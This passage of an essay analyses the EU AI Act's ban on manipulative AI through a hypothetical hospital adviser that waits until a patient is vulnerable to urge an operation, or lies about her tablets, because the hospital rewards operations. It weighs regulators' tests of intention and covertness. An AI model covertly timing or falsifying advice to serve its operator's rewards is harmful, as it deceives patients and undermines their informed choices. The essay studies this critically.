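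Influencing people openly doesn't automatically excuse a system. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Under the European Commission's guidelines, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

The adviser that waits until Thursday might well meet the second condition, since the guidelines say that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, vulnerabilities or "situational factors", and a friend's phone call is a situational factor. It might also meet the third, because the European Commission's account of an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, and she didn't know why the adviser had waited. The fourth condition, significant harm, is the obstacle, because she recovered and is grateful. Even the lie about the tablets might escape this ban,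 unless a regulator counted an operation obtained by deceit, and two months in bed, as significant harm. Other laws would apply to the lie. Under Recital 29, the ban also doesn't affect lawful medical practices that meet medical standards, for example on explicit consent.

The European Commission interprets the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It leaves lawful persuasion outside the ban, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* highlights the Commission's statement that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative.

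The Act goes further than English law by requiring a regulator to consider what the person would otherwise have decided, so the regulator needs a baseline. *Undue Influence* (2002) describes an English appeal, decided soon after *Etridge*, in which the court held that a complainant needn't prove she would have refused but for the influence. If the baseline is the adviser saying nothing, even a balanced account can lead the patient to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and only the Act's other conditions protect that account. The guidelines usually use an average member of the targeted group as the benchmark, but they let regulators consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it would be in nearly every case involving this adviser.

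The Act has an advantage over the courts because a case can begin even if the patient is content and never complains. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The authorities would still have to show harm.

### What the authors of the primer wanted changed

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong, who wrote the primer on concept extrapolation, criticised a draft of the Act in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022). The draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and they wanted it to cover other ways of changing behaviour and preferences. They also wanted it to treat anyone whose psychological differences a system could exploit as vulnerable, and to count lost time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion as harms.

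The final text partly meets the first demand. It covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that aren't subliminal, but it still refers to distorted behaviour, not distorted preferences. The guidelines focus on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. If harm to an unmanipulated opinion counted, the Thursday case could fall under the ban, though a regulator would then have to decide, without an injury as evidence, whether her opinion was manipulated.

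*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) offered definitions for a later draft of the Act. It defines an informed decision as one made with full comprehension of the relevant information, outcomes and alternatives, free of manipulation, and with an understanding of the AI's influence. Hardly any patient fully comprehends an operation, so even the doctor's patient would fail this standard if it were taken literally. The definition also makes every manipulated decision uninformed, so the Act's separate requirement of an impaired decision would exclude very little.

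Their test for intention, which they take from Ashton, is more useful. Under this test, a system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that the action will bring it about, and benefits from it. The test applies to a machine without any claim about its inner life. An ordinary program might fail any of the four parts. The adviser meets the first three for nearly everything it says, because it has other sentences available and can forecast where each one leads. Advisers therefore differ only on the fourth part, which depends on what the hospital rewards. If the hospital rewards operations, the adviser that waits until Thursday is aiming at an operation, and so is the one that gives a balanced account because that raises her chance from 30% to 55%.

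They therefore add covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Covertness distinguishes the hidden wait from the balanced account, but they warn that it is only a proxy, since people can know that someone is making them feel guilty and give in anyway.

*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains why regulators find such distinctions hard to draw. The algorithm registers only that it acted and that a person then did something. Finding out whether it informed her, changed her mood or changed what she wants takes much more research. The primer recommends that policymakers have AI systems tested on data quite unlike their training data, and retested regularly in case their abilities have changed. After every upgrade to a hospital adviser, a regulator could require the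 comparison of rewards described earlier, to see whether better forecasts have changed the evenings when the adviser speaks.
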